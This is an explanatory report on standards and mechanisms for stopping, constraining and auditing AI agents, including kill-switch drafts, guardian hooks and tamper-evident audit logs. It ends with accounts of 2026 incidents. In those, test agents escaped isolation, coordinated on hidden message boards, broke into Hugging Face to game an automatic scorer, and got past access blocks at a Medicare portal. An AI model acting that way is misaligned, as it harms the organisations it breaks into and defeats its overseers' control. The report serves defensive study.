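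In July 2026 a group of engineers submitted an Internet-Draft on interrupting agents, *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026), known as the ICON problem statement. It concerns agents that manage telecommunications networks, but most of its complaints apply to other agents too. According to the draft, companies now stop agents with tools built for ordinary software, by killing the process, revoking its key, suspending its account or blocking it on the network.

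These methods can work, but killing a process saves none of the agent's work, leaves no record and can't target a single kind of action. If someone kills an agent after it has changed five of ten routers, the network may end up in a state nobody planned. Some toolkits offer finer control. LangGraph, for example, lets a developer pause an agent and ask a person for guidance. But the pause is part of the agent's code, so a supervisor outside the toolkit has no standard way to trigger it.

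Wu identifies four gaps:

- There is no standard interface through which an authorized outsider can order an intervention and be sure of a response.
- An agent usually either runs or doesn't. A supervisor might instead want to redirect it, narrow its scope, save its state, suspend one task or undo its last actions.
- Stopping an agent does not reliably save what someone would need to resume its work.
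- No mechanism continuously compares an agent's behaviour with its rules and triggers a proportionate response.

The last gap matters because a network agent works too fast for people to review its every action. But automatic systems will also intervene by mistake, and the draft doesn't discuss how many false alarms a company should tolerate.

ICON is meant to prepare for a protocol. Its engineers want to agree on the requirements before they choose a solution, so it defines no messages, chooses no enforcement point and contains nothing to adopt yet. It is an individual draft and expires on 7 January 2027 unless it is renewed.

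### AITLP: the life of an agent in eight states

The Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP) is much more specific. Larsson (2026), in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, treats agents like employees in a hierarchy, with ranks from "intern" to "partner". Each has a certificate and a signed manifest that lists its permitted tools, spending limits and supervisor. An agent is always in one of eight states:

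| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Initializing | Someone is building the agent, and it may not act on anything outside. |
| Stopped | The agent is ready but not running. |
| Starting | The agent is going through its start-up steps. |
| Running | The agent is working normally. |
| Failed | The agent has met an error that it can't recover from. |
| Stopping | The agent is shutting down. |
| Retiring | The agent accepts no new tasks and prepares to hand over. |
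| Retired | Its certificate is revoked and its notes are in an archive. |

The draft requires suspension in several situations, but none of the states is "suspended". Developers have to guess whether a suspended agent counts as stopped, failed or something else, and two companies may guess differently.

An agent must retire when its principal or a supervising agent with the right to terminate others tells it to. It then accepts no new tasks, has up to five minutes to finish current ones, writes a "testament" for its successor, and revokes its own certificate. At 2 calls a second, it could make 600 calls in those five minutes. The procedure makes sense for an agent at the end of its contract, but a hijacked agent would not follow it.

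For emergencies, Larsson requires the system around the agent to suspend it. It must do so immediately if two of five warning signs occur within 60 seconds:

- a request close to or above the size limit
- output in the wrong format
- a detected prompt injection attempt
- spending more than half the session's budget
- a call to a forbidden tool

The system must then reject all the agent's waiting and unfinished requests, and the agent may resume only with its principal's authorization. For a single warning sign, one section of the rules requires suspension, but a later section allows the agent to continue until someone responds.

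Enforcement takes place in a check that must run before each tool call. Other agents must also verify an agent's certificate, which provides a second enforcement point. A certificate may last up to 90 days, but Larsson recommends 30, with automatic renewal. An agent making 2 calls a second could make more than five million in 30 days, so the design depends on revocation taking effect within seconds, as promised. Agents with a poor connection may continue for at most five minutes, and only with low-risk actions.

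The AITLP draft specifies a message for checking an agent's health, and the agent must reply within 30 seconds. It also sets out who may order an agent's retirement and what happens next, but it gives no format for the order. AITLP is meant for use inside an organisation, so the airline couldn't use it to retire somebody else's seat agent. No IETF working group has adopted the draft, and the April 2026 version was due to expire on 5 October.

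### The Agent Control Standard: a verdict before each action

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) pauses an agent before each important action and asks a separate program for a verdict, rather than trying to stop a running agent from a distance. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the release of version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026. The release was announced by Zenity, a security company whose chief technology officer is one of the standard's creators.

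The software that runs the agent contains hooks, points where it must ask before continuing. According to the Agent Control Standard, a hook fires when the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The hook sends the details to a "guardian agent", which applies the company's policy and replies with a verdict. The launch announcement lists allow, deny and modify as the verdicts, and Fogel adds asking about the action and deferring it.

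OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, a closely similar design, includes sample messages. Adapted to the $60 seat, the request could be:

```
{
  "method": "guardian/evaluate",
  "params": {
    "hook": "toolCallRequest",
    "context": {
      "tool": "buy_seat",
      "parameters": { "seat": "14C", "price": 60 },
      "session": "ana-trip-1"
    }
  }
}
```

The guardian could reply:

```
{
  "result": {
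    "action": "DENY",
    "reason": "The total would be $530 and the limit is $500"
  }
}
```

A "modify" verdict changes the action instead. In one sample, an agent requests every detail of every customer from a database, and the guardian limits the request to the names and numbers of 100 customers.

A guardian can stop an agent by denying all its actions from a certain moment. This is fast because no token has to expire and no notice has to be delivered. The operator can also block one kind of action and let the rest continue. But the enforcement point is inside the operator's system. Like the browser check in a permission manifest, it can restrain a hijacked model but not an operator who removes it, and the airline can't see whether the operator has the hooks in place.

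The operator also has to decide what an agent does if the guardian doesn't respond. If the agent continues, an attacker can disable every control by overloading the guardian. If it halts, a fault in the guardian halts every agent. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a separate project with the same initials, includes "fail-closed" rules that block an action when its policy check fails.

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) has a small mandatory core and optional layers for tracing and for listing an agent's components. Its links to other protocols were incomplete at the start. The roadmap in one copy of its code repository leaves "deny" and "modify" operations for MCP and A2A to a third version. In September 2026 OWASP (2026), a community that publishes security guidance, announced that it had received the standard as a donation, but gave no adoption figures. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security,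 helped write ACS and is building it into its products, but this doesn't show that many agents use it.

### Half-finished transactions

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause damage. Suppose Ana's agent has paid for the flight and is holding a hotel room, but has not yet booked the train between them. If Ana stops it then, she has a flight but no train, and the hotel is holding a room that someone else could have used.

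One remedy is to define an undo step for every action, such as refunding a ticket or releasing a hotel room. After a stop, the system runs these steps in reverse order, starting with the last completed action. But some actions can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable fare or sending an email that someone has already read. The stop can also block an undo step. If the hotel revokes the agent's token, the agent can no longer release the room.

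The hotel can avoid this by letting unpaid holds lapse after, for example, 15 minutes, whoever made them. It could also replace the agent's token with one that permits only releasing rooms. The second method is more precise, but a runaway agent could use that token to release a room that Ana wants to keep. For most bookings, letting unpaid holds lapse is simpler and safer.

Agents should therefore put off irreversible steps as long as possible. Ana's agent could first hold the flight, the train and the room, and pay only when it has all three. A stop before the payment then costs her nothing, and a stop is less likely to leave her with half a trip.

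Saved states help a successor resume a stopped agent's work, but they can also lead it to repeat completed actions. AITLP requires an agent to save its context and task list before every high-risk operation. If the operator stops the agent just after it pays an airline, the latest saved state still lists the payment as unfinished. A successor that relies on this list will pay again unless it first checks with the airline or the airline rejects repeated orders.

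### Passing a stop down the chain

Suppose Ana's agent has hired the seat agent, which has hired the payment agent, and each makes 2 calls a second with its own new token, which lasts 600 seconds. If a stop signal takes 5 seconds to travel each link, it reaches the services these three agents call after 5, 10 and 15 seconds respectively. At most 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 calls can still succeed. If the seat agent's operator fails to pass the signal on, the payment agent can keep working until its token expires, and the limit rises to 10 + 20 + 1,200 = 1,230 calls.

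A better arrangement is for every token in the chain to contain the permission that Ana originally signed, so that a service can check whether she has revoked it without relying on the agents in the middle. A single revocation then makes all the later tokens useless as soon as the services know about it. The services have to look up the revocation or be notified of it, and whoever runs the lookup can see where Ana's agents are working.

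CAEP could carry the notice, since one message can cover every session that matches a combination of details. Its examples combine a user, a device and a customer organisation. To end the sessions for Ana's trip without ending her others, the companies in the chain would have to agree on another detail, such as a trip number. The message would still not affect a payment agent that uses its own company's credentials, because that agent's access never came from Ana.

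### Proving that a stop worked

Nobody can easily prove that an agent has stopped everywhere. The shared-signals framework includes acknowledgements, but Identiverse's *CAEP Deep Dive* (2023) describes CAEP's events as "non-prescriptive", so the receiver decides how to respond. The airline's acknowledgement shows only that the message arrived. To check whether the airline acted on it, Ana's login company could present the revoked token in a harmless request and see whether the airline refuses.

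Reports from the agent are weaker evidence that it has stopped. In AITLP, a supervisor must treat a missing health report as a failure and begin recovery or termination. The rule is sensible, but an agent that has stopped answering may still be buying tickets. A hijacked agent could also falsely report that it has stopped. In either case, the supervisor should revoke the agent's certificate.

The operator can check on its own machines that the program has ended, but outsiders have to trust its word. The strongest outside evidence is services' records of when they last accepted a request from the agent and which requests they refused afterwards. This evidence leaves out any service that nobody asked for its records and any copy of the agent that uses a different key.

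### Who may press the button?

If anyone could send a stop signal, a company could easily use one to harm a competitor. The sender therefore has to prove who it is, and the receiver has to know what that sender is allowed to stop. Senders can prove their identity by signing the signal, but this makes the signing key a target. A thief with a login company's key could disconnect all its customers at once.

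An outsider can abuse automatic stops without holding any key. Two of AITLP's five warning signs are a very large request and a detected prompt injection attempt, and one long message full of obvious attack phrases can cause both. The system must then suspend the agent and reject its waiting requests until the agent's principal authorizes it to resume. A rival airline could keep a travel-booking agent offline by sending such a message every morning. The system could instead discard the hostile message and suspend the agent only if the agent's own behaviour changes.

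Censorship becomes possible when one organisation can stop an agent everywhere. If Amazon blocks Muse, Muse can still shop elsewhere, but if Amazon could have Muse's certificate revoked, every service that checks certificates would refuse it. A government could use the same power against a newspaper's agent that collects public documents. Larsson wants no single company or government to control the root of AITLP's certificate system. However, each organisation or industry has its own certificate authority below the root, and a court or ministry could put pressure on those authorities.

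The safest general rule is that each party can stop only what it is responsible for. Ana can end any permission she gave. The airline can refuse the agent on its own site and report the problem to the operator. The operator can suspend its own software. Anyone who wants an agent stopped everywhere should have to give evidence to the operator or a court.

This rule is slow if the operator doesn't respond while its agent is causing serious harm. A short emergency stop could limit the harm in the meantime. For example, one authorized person could suspend an agent for 15 minutes, and a second person from a different organisation would have to agree to any extension. A false alarm would then delay Ana only briefly, though even 15 minutes could be harmful if the agent manages a telephone network or a hospital's supplies. The order should also give a reason, so that the operator can contest it.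 CAEP has optional fields for the reason and for the kind of party that initiated the change, but the interoperability draft makes only the reason compulsory.

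## Audit records: tracing an action back through a chain of agents

A week after the booking, Ana disputes the $530 total. Her agent's operator, the seat agent's operator and the airline may all have logs, but the names for Ana, the agents and the purchase can differ from log to log. Someone has to match the entries across the logs to find out how the total exceeded her $500 limit.

A group of engineers wants the IETF to standardise the records needed to trace an action back through a chain of agents. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) argues that system logs, tracing tools and authorization systems each capture only part of what happened, but provide no common way to link a user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions in force and the resulting actions across several companies.

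### The AUDIT proposal

Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson made the proposal in May 2026 with Henk Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle. Most of it combines existing work:

| Existing work | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Who is acting for whom |
| WIMSE | Names for running programs |
| W3C Trace Context | An identifier that follows a request from one system to the next |
| RATS | Evidence of what software a machine is running |
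| SCITT | A register that issues receipts for the records it accepts |
| vCon | A format for recording conversations |

Only a data model for the records would be entirely new. HTTP would also need a header to carry the audit information, and OAuth tokens might carry it too.

Some engineers questioned how the proposal would fit with other groups' work. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with WIMSE and OAuth. The proposal lists six IETF groups with overlapping technology. Its supporters can reply that somebody has to connect these technologies, and in a message to the WIMSE group, Kühlewind suggested using that group's identifiers. The objection still matters because if two groups standardised different names for the same running agent, its records would be harder to join.

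Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to that message, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some links use cookies, API keys or homemade session tokens instead of OAuth. For example, an agent in Ana's browser uses her cookie, and the seat agent may pay through an API key. An HTTP header could still carry an identifier over those links, but there would be a serious gap because no signed token would connect the identifier to a permission.

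The IETF declined the first request for a session on 6 July, according to the history of Kühlewind's proposal. At the November meeting in San Francisco, AUDIT then got a "birds of a feather" session, where engineers discuss whether a problem needs a working group. The agenda set aside 10 minutes for the architecture, 15 for use cases, 10 for the charter and 30 for open discussion. The use cases covered end users, companies setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The rules excluded presentations of solution drafts, so the session was about the scope of the problem.

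There appears to be no published result yet. Flanagan, writing on 1 December, mentions the session but reports no decision on a working group.

### What a useful record holds

A record of an action should give the principal, every agent in the chain, the permission relied on, the action, its result, the time and any human approval. The seat agent's record of buying Ana's seat could look like this, though the field names are only an illustration:

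```
{
  "trace": "7c1e",
  "record": 4,
  "follows": 3,
  "principal": "ana",
  "chain": ["trips.example/anas-agent",
            "seats.example/seat-agent"],
  "permission": "token T9, scope seats:book, no price limit",
  "action": "buy seat 14C",
  "result": "confirmed, $60",
  "time": "2026-12-03T10:02:31Z",
  "approval": "none"
}
```

The chain includes each operator's domain because an agent's credentials may have expired by the time somebody investigates. Some products already distinguish the agent from the user in their logs. If Slackbot edits a document for someone, Slack adds "acting_agent: Slackbot" to the detailed log entry. That entry covers one agent inside one company's product, whereas Ana's booking involves two agents and an airline.

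The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends recording where an agent came from, the scope of its authority and the context in which it acted. Investigators could then reconstruct both what the agents did and how authority passed through the system. *EP Architecture* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, lists what an auditor, insurer or regulator may need to establish months later. The list includes the policy in force and "consumption", which presumably means whether an agent had already used up an approval.

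The permission field has to record what the agent was allowed to do at the time of the action. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the main draft behind AUDIT, calls authorization a "time-evolving state" because an agent can gain permissions in the middle of a task. If Ana's agent could only search at 10:00 and received permission to book at 10:01, someone reading a log that shows only its current permissions could wrongly conclude that it could already book at 10:00.

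The full booking could produce five records, each with the trace identifier "7c1e":

| No. | Who keeps it | Permission relied on | Action and result | Human approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's agent | Ana's instruction, at most $500 | Starts the task | Ana gave the instruction | 10:00:00 |
| 2 | Airline | Token T8, for search and booking | Sells the flight for $470 | Ana approved $470 | 10:01:40 |
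| 3 | Ana's agent | Ana's instruction, $30 left | Asks the seat agent for an aisle seat and gives no price limit | None | 10:02:05 |
| 4 | Seat agent | Token T9, for booking seats | Buys 14C for $60 | None | 10:02:31 |
| 5 | Airline | Token T9 | Sells 14C, total now $530 | None received | 10:02:32 |

Together, the records show where the mistake happened. Ana's agent had $30 left to spend but didn't pass that limit on in record 3. The seat agent then bought a seat within its permission, and the airline had no limit to enforce. The airline's two records alone would show only that somebody with a valid token bought a seat.

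### A missing record and a broken trace

Suppose the seat agent keeps no records, so number 4 is missing. The investigator can see that Ana's agent asked for an aisle seat and that the airline sold 14C half a minute later, but can't tell whether the seat agent considered a free seat first, misread the price or passed the job to another agent. If the seat agent's operator claims that Ana's agent had agreed to $60 in a separate message, the investigator can check that claim only against the log of Ana's agent.

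Suppose instead that the seat agent does keep records but uses its own identifier, "Q55", and sends that to the airline. Records 1 to 3 carry "7c1e" and records 4 and 5 carry "Q55". Someone who searches for "7c1e" can follow the records only as far as the request for a seat. The sale appears only under "Q55", in records that don't show who asked for it.

The investigator could probably link the records here through the booking reference, since it covers both the flight and the seat. A seat search or an unpaid hold may have no such reference, so the investigator would have to match records by time. If the seat agent's operator makes 20 holds a second for its customers, and the two companies' clocks may differ by a second in either direction, about 40 holds could match. The seat agent could avoid this problem by recording once that "Q55" continues "7c1e".

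### How a trace identifier joins records

W3C Trace Context defines an HTTP header that carries an identifier from one system to the next. The header has four parts: a version number, a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal digits, an ID for the step that sent the request, and flags. One flag shows whether the sender may have recorded the step. In Ana's case, it could work like this:

1. Ana's agent creates a random trace ID for the booking. It sends the trace ID to the seat agent together with the ID of its own step.
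2. The seat agent stores both. It creates a new step ID for its purchase and notes that this step followed the request from Ana's agent.
3. The seat agent sends the airline the same trace ID and its new step ID.
4. The airline stores these with the sale. An investigator later collects every record with that trace ID and uses the step IDs to put them in order.

If Ana's agent had hired three agents at once, the step IDs would also show which of them made each purchase. Nobody has to run a central database, but the companies have to hand over their records in a dispute.

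A dishonest agent can, however, invent a trace ID or copy another customer's, and the airline can't tell from the header. Trace Context also allows a company to restart the trace at the edge of its network. If an authorization server put the trace ID inside a signed token, a possibility raised in the AUDIT proposal, the seat agent couldn't change the ID without invalidating the signature, but it could still leave the ID out of its own log.

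Tracing tools also often keep only a sample of requests to save space. If the airline kept one trace in a hundred, it would have a 99% chance of having no trace of Ana's seat purchase. Audit records therefore need to cover every purchase. The Sovereign Trust Plane, a gateway product from Traefik Labs, sends audit records separately from ordinary monitoring data and does not sample them, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026).

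### Hash chains, checkpoints and receipts

The seat agent's operator could edit record 4 after Ana complains, for instance by changing $60 to $30. A hash chain makes such edits visible. The operator's software computes a digest for each new record *rᵢ* from that record and the previous digest:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*),

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Each digest therefore depends on all the earlier records.

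A toy version uses *hᵢ* = (7 × *hᵢ₋₁* + *rᵢ*) mod 101 and starts from 0. Suppose the operator logs three sales, of $60 for Ana's seat, then $25 and $40 for other customers. The digests are 60, 41 and 24. If the operator later changes the first sale to $30, they become 30, 33 and 69. Anyone who remembers that the chain ended in 24 can tell that something has changed. (It is easy to find other amounts that give 24 in this toy version, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

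If only the operator has the digests, the chain gives no protection, because the operator can edit the sale and recompute every digest from that point on. The operator therefore has to give the latest digest to an outsider from time to time. Traefik's product leaves its gateway's logs in the customer's storage and puts digests of them in a transparency log, a register designed to accept additions but no changes. The product signs regular checkpoints of the register, and separately administered witnesses can confirm that nobody has rewritten or shortened the history they have seen. Traefik's founder, Emile Vauge, says that this works even if the operator controls both the log and its signing key. His claim applies only to history that a witness has already seen, so with hourly checkpoints the operator has up to an hour to change a new record without detection.

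A transparency log can also prove that it contains a particular record without showing the rest. It combines the records' digests in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one digest remains. In a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, proving that record 4 is included takes only 20 other digests. Those digests and a signed checkpoint can serve as the log's receipt, which the seat agent could send to Ana's agent right after the purchase.

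Signed receipts between the agents would help even without a public register. When the seat agent accepts the task, it signs a receipt containing the hash of the request. After the purchase, it signs another with the seat and the price. If its operator later claims that the task never arrived, or that the price was $30, Ana's agent can produce the receipts. Her agent has to ask for them at the time, since an operator has little reason to sign one after a dispute begins.

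### Actions that nobody recorded

Hash chains and receipts protect only records that exist. If the seat agent calls the payment agent and neither logs the call, both logs can still pass every check. A gap in the numbering would reveal a deleted record, but an action that nobody logged leaves no gap. The best hope of discovering it is a record kept by somebody else, such as the bank that made the payment.

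Even carefully built logs can omit some requests. Cloudflare's *Audit logs (version 2)* (2026) cover about 95% of the company's products, but at their general release in March they did not include requests to view data or requests refused with a 4xx error. They would have had no entry for an agent that only read a customer's settings, or for one that tried a forbidden change and failed. Cloudflare planned to restore logging for sensitive read requests. Refusals matter too, because a series of them can reveal a runaway or hijacked agent before one of its requests succeeds. Traefik's records include requests its gateway refuses.

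A complete log can still look normal during an attack. Six national cyber agencies, quoted by Zuplo, warn that when someone tricks an agent into misusing a trusted identity, the system produces "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection".

### The reason behind an action

Like A2A's task history, the five records don't show why the seat agent chose 14C. The agent's operator could record the instructions, web pages and tool results that the model received, and the text it produced. If a saved web page contained a planted instruction, an investigator would have a good lead. The AUDIT proposal lists Birkholz's draft on verifiable records of agent conversations, which concerns this kind of evidence.

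It would not prove that the instruction caused the purchase. The model might have chosen 14C anyway, and its explanation, even if signed, may be wrong. Investigators could run the agent again without the planted text to see whether it makes the same choice. They would need the same model version and settings, and might have to repeat the test many times because models can answer the same input differently.

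Hardware can provide evidence of which software ran. TRACE, an open specification under the Linux Foundation, uses special processor features to back up a signed record that links an agent's software, policies, tools and data classifications. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's reference library in ten weeks, though downloads don't show how many companies use it with real agents.

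TRACE could help show that the seat agent's operator ran the approved version with its spending policy switched on. The seat agent's hardware can't confirm that the airline issued the seat, so an investigator also needs the airline's record. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says people may not always be able to predict how agents reason but can "prove what they actually did", which is too broad a claim for Ana's case.

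### Attribution without accountability

Konstantinos Komaitis and Rumman Chowdhury warned in Tech Policy Press in September 2026 that attribution may survive technically "while accountability disappears in practice" if the chain of agents, platforms and tools becomes opaque. They think technical standards are difficult but achievable, and that it is harder to settle who decides how to divide responsibility and what choices people have when the negotiating parties are powerful companies.

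Ana could still have to pay the $60 even if all five records exist and connect every step to a company. The airline could reply that it sold a seat to an agent with a valid token. The seat agent's operator could reply that it received a request for an aisle seat and bought one. The operator of Ana's own agent could point to its terms of service, in which she accepted responsibility for her agent's purchases.

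Better logs would not change this result without a rule about who pays. A rule could make an operator bear the cost if its agent receives a spending limit and fails to pass it on. Ana would then win the case on the evidence of record 3. But the operator of her agent keeps that record, so the rule would also have to cover missing records. Counting a missing record against the company that should have kept it would give operators a reason to keep good records.

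Legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said at the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that she welcomed the industry's work on evidence but thought trust would also need regulation in the long term. The article concludes from another session that companies have ideas about how to deliver and trace evidence but haven't worked out which evidence to require, or when.

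### Privacy and trade secrets

A trace ID adds to the tracking risk that agent identifiers already carry, because it is meant to join records from different companies. Flanagan points out that nobody in a transaction like Ana's necessarily needs all the details, and asks who might eventually piece them together. If Ana's agent used one trace ID for a year, it would link her flight to her clinic appointment and her search for a new job. With a new random ID for each task, the ID would link only the records of that task.

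The seat agent's operator also has trade secrets to protect, such as its suppliers and commissions. It could keep its internal log private and publish only the log's digest. If a court or an independent auditor later asked for the log, the digest would show whether the operator had changed it.

Selective disclosure allows a company to reveal some fields of a signed record and hide others. For each field, the seat agent's software picks a random value called a salt and computes

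*d* = *H*(salt ‖ field name ‖ value).

It then signs the list of digests instead of the fields. To prove the price, the operator shows the word "price", the value "$60" and the salt for that field. Ana's bank recomputes the digest, finds it in the signed list, and learns nothing about the other fields. The salt stops anyone from finding Ana's seat by hashing every seat number on the plane.

The method is weak in disputes because the operator chooses what to reveal. The operator could show the price and hide that nobody approved it. The dispute rules should therefore list the fields each party must disclose, such as the permission, the price and the approval, and leave the rest private.

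### Storage and retention

An agent that makes 2 calls a second produces 172,800 records a day. At one kilobyte each, they take up about 63 gigabytes a year, or 2.5 terabytes for forty copies of the agent. Storing only a 32-byte digest of each record would take about 2 gigabytes a year per copy, but a digest is useless as evidence once the original record is gone. Screenshots and full model inputs would take far more space. An operator could keep detailed records of purchases and brief ones of searches, but might then lose the details of a search that would have explained a purchase.

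Companies also delete their logs at different times. Cloudflare keeps the audit logs described above for 18 months. Since 30 April 2026, Slack has kept its audit logs for at most two years, though customers can export them. Exports of Slack's search logs cover only the last 90 days. A joined trail is complete only until the first company deletes its part. If the airline keeps records for 18 months and the seat agent for 30 days, an investigator who starts on day 31 will find the seat agent's records gone.

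A sensible minimum is to keep a purchase record for as long as Ana can dispute the charge. If she disputes it, every company in the chain should keep its records until the case ends, so someone must tell them all about the dispute. Companies could delete search records much sooner if no purchase followed.

An operator can delete personal records even if a transparency log never removes anything, as long as the log holds only digests of salted records. Once the operator deletes Ana's record and its salts, the digest remains in the log, but nobody can practically recover her details from it. The operator's deletion doesn't remove any copies that the airline or her bank received, so each copy needs its own deletion date.

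## The 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents in 2026 show how identity, permission, logging and stop mechanisms work when an agent doesn't cooperate. In June, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running all of these agents in training or tests, and nobody had told them to enter either system.

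### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report of 26 August 2026:

| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. | One team at OpenAI |
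| 27 June | Agents in a test probe OpenAI's research network. | A monitoring tool. Staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service. | A monitoring system. OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents regain internet access and start a new message board. | Apparently nobody at OpenAI until 19 July |
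| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face, which announces a security incident on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. | A monitoring tool |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in. | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing what they had found |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

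OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received test tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it pass them anyway.

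The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that these agents made errors and may have described the attackers too charitably. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Their remit did not include assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked, so the dates in the table are based on OpenAI's own account.

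OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in, and four from Hugging Face's announcement, to work out that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the online storage account the agents had used.

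### The Medicare portal

The Medicare agent was researching public spending on medicines. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that it asked for data, was refused, and then entered an old portal belonging to the agency Services Australia. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files from the portal. The AI Incident Database adds that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. The statistics were totals rather than individual records, and the government believes that the agent did not access any personal data.

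The access took place on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training, after the Hugging Face break-in came to light. It told the government 30 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing a generic address for reports of security flaws, which staff reportedly check once a day.

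OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his testimony that OpenAI's staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for a technical contact.

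### Would a signature or a stop contact have helped?

OpenAI and the outside researchers did not ask which primitives would have changed these results, so the answers here and in the next part are inferences from the published accounts, except where a source is named.

An agent that is breaking the rules has no reason to sign its requests, so the signature would have to come from the operator's network. If OpenAI had run a gateway that signed every request leaving its research systems, this would have worked only partly at Hugging Face, because some of the agents' traffic arrived through other companies' services, which could have dropped the signature. Hugging Face did have the name of an OpenAI server in its records, but anyone could have planted that name. A valid signature would have given Hugging Face good reason to call OpenAI during the break-in, up to nine days earlier.

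The Medicare agent was looking for public data on government websites, so its requests probably left OpenAI by an ordinary route where a gateway could have signed them. A signature would have put OpenAI's name in the portal's records on 18 June. That alone would have changed little, because nobody at the agency seems to have noticed the intrusion. It would have been more useful later, when the agency needed to find everything the agent had done.

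A contact for urgent stop requests helps a victim only if the victim knows whom to contact. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. The person who answers must also be willing and able to act. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the test continue. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, and in between an agent created a new administrator account. OpenAI reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

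In the Medicare case, nobody at the agency would have sent a stop request, because nobody there knew about the agent. An operator could already warn the agency through its generic email address. An inbox with someone on duty might have saved a day or so, but OpenAI's decision to wait accounts for nearly all of the 30 days.

### Would limited credentials or joined records have helped?

Before July, OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for a service that supplied software packages. The agents used it to leave one another messages, which did not require exploiting any flaw. A separate credential for each agent, valid only for downloading packages during one test, would probably have prevented this first message board. It would not have prevented the second, because the agents found another way to leave messages after OpenAI removed the shared credential following the incident of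 5 July.

Tighter limits on credentials at OpenAI would also not have applied to those the agents found elsewhere. On 10 July an agent discovered 14 working Hugging Face credentials, all with write permission, that their owners had left exposed on the internet. If those credentials had been read-only, or had expired an hour after they were created, the agents would have found it harder to get started. The agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems, so these limits might only have delayed them.

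Limiting the Medicare agent's network access would have mattered more than limiting its credentials. OpenAI could have restricted it to fetching pages from a list of public websites and blocked it from submitting anything. That would probably have stopped it from writing files to the agency's server. It might still have read internal files if the portal returned them in response to an ordinary request, a flaw only the agency could fix.

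Joined records would have made the greatest difference at Hugging Face, starting with records inside OpenAI. One team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May. On 5 July, the leaders handling the security incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They repaired the service, the tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in began four days later. If the leaders had seen the earlier observations alongside their own, they might have treated the agents as the problem and kept the tests off.

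OpenAI and Hugging Face made the attribution by matching records, though by luck, when OpenAI asked about credentials that Hugging Face already knew had been stolen. They could have made the same comparison on 17 July by exchanging hashes of the affected credentials, which would have shown a match without revealing the credentials. That would have saved three days, but only if OpenAI had already gathered the files its agents had left online.

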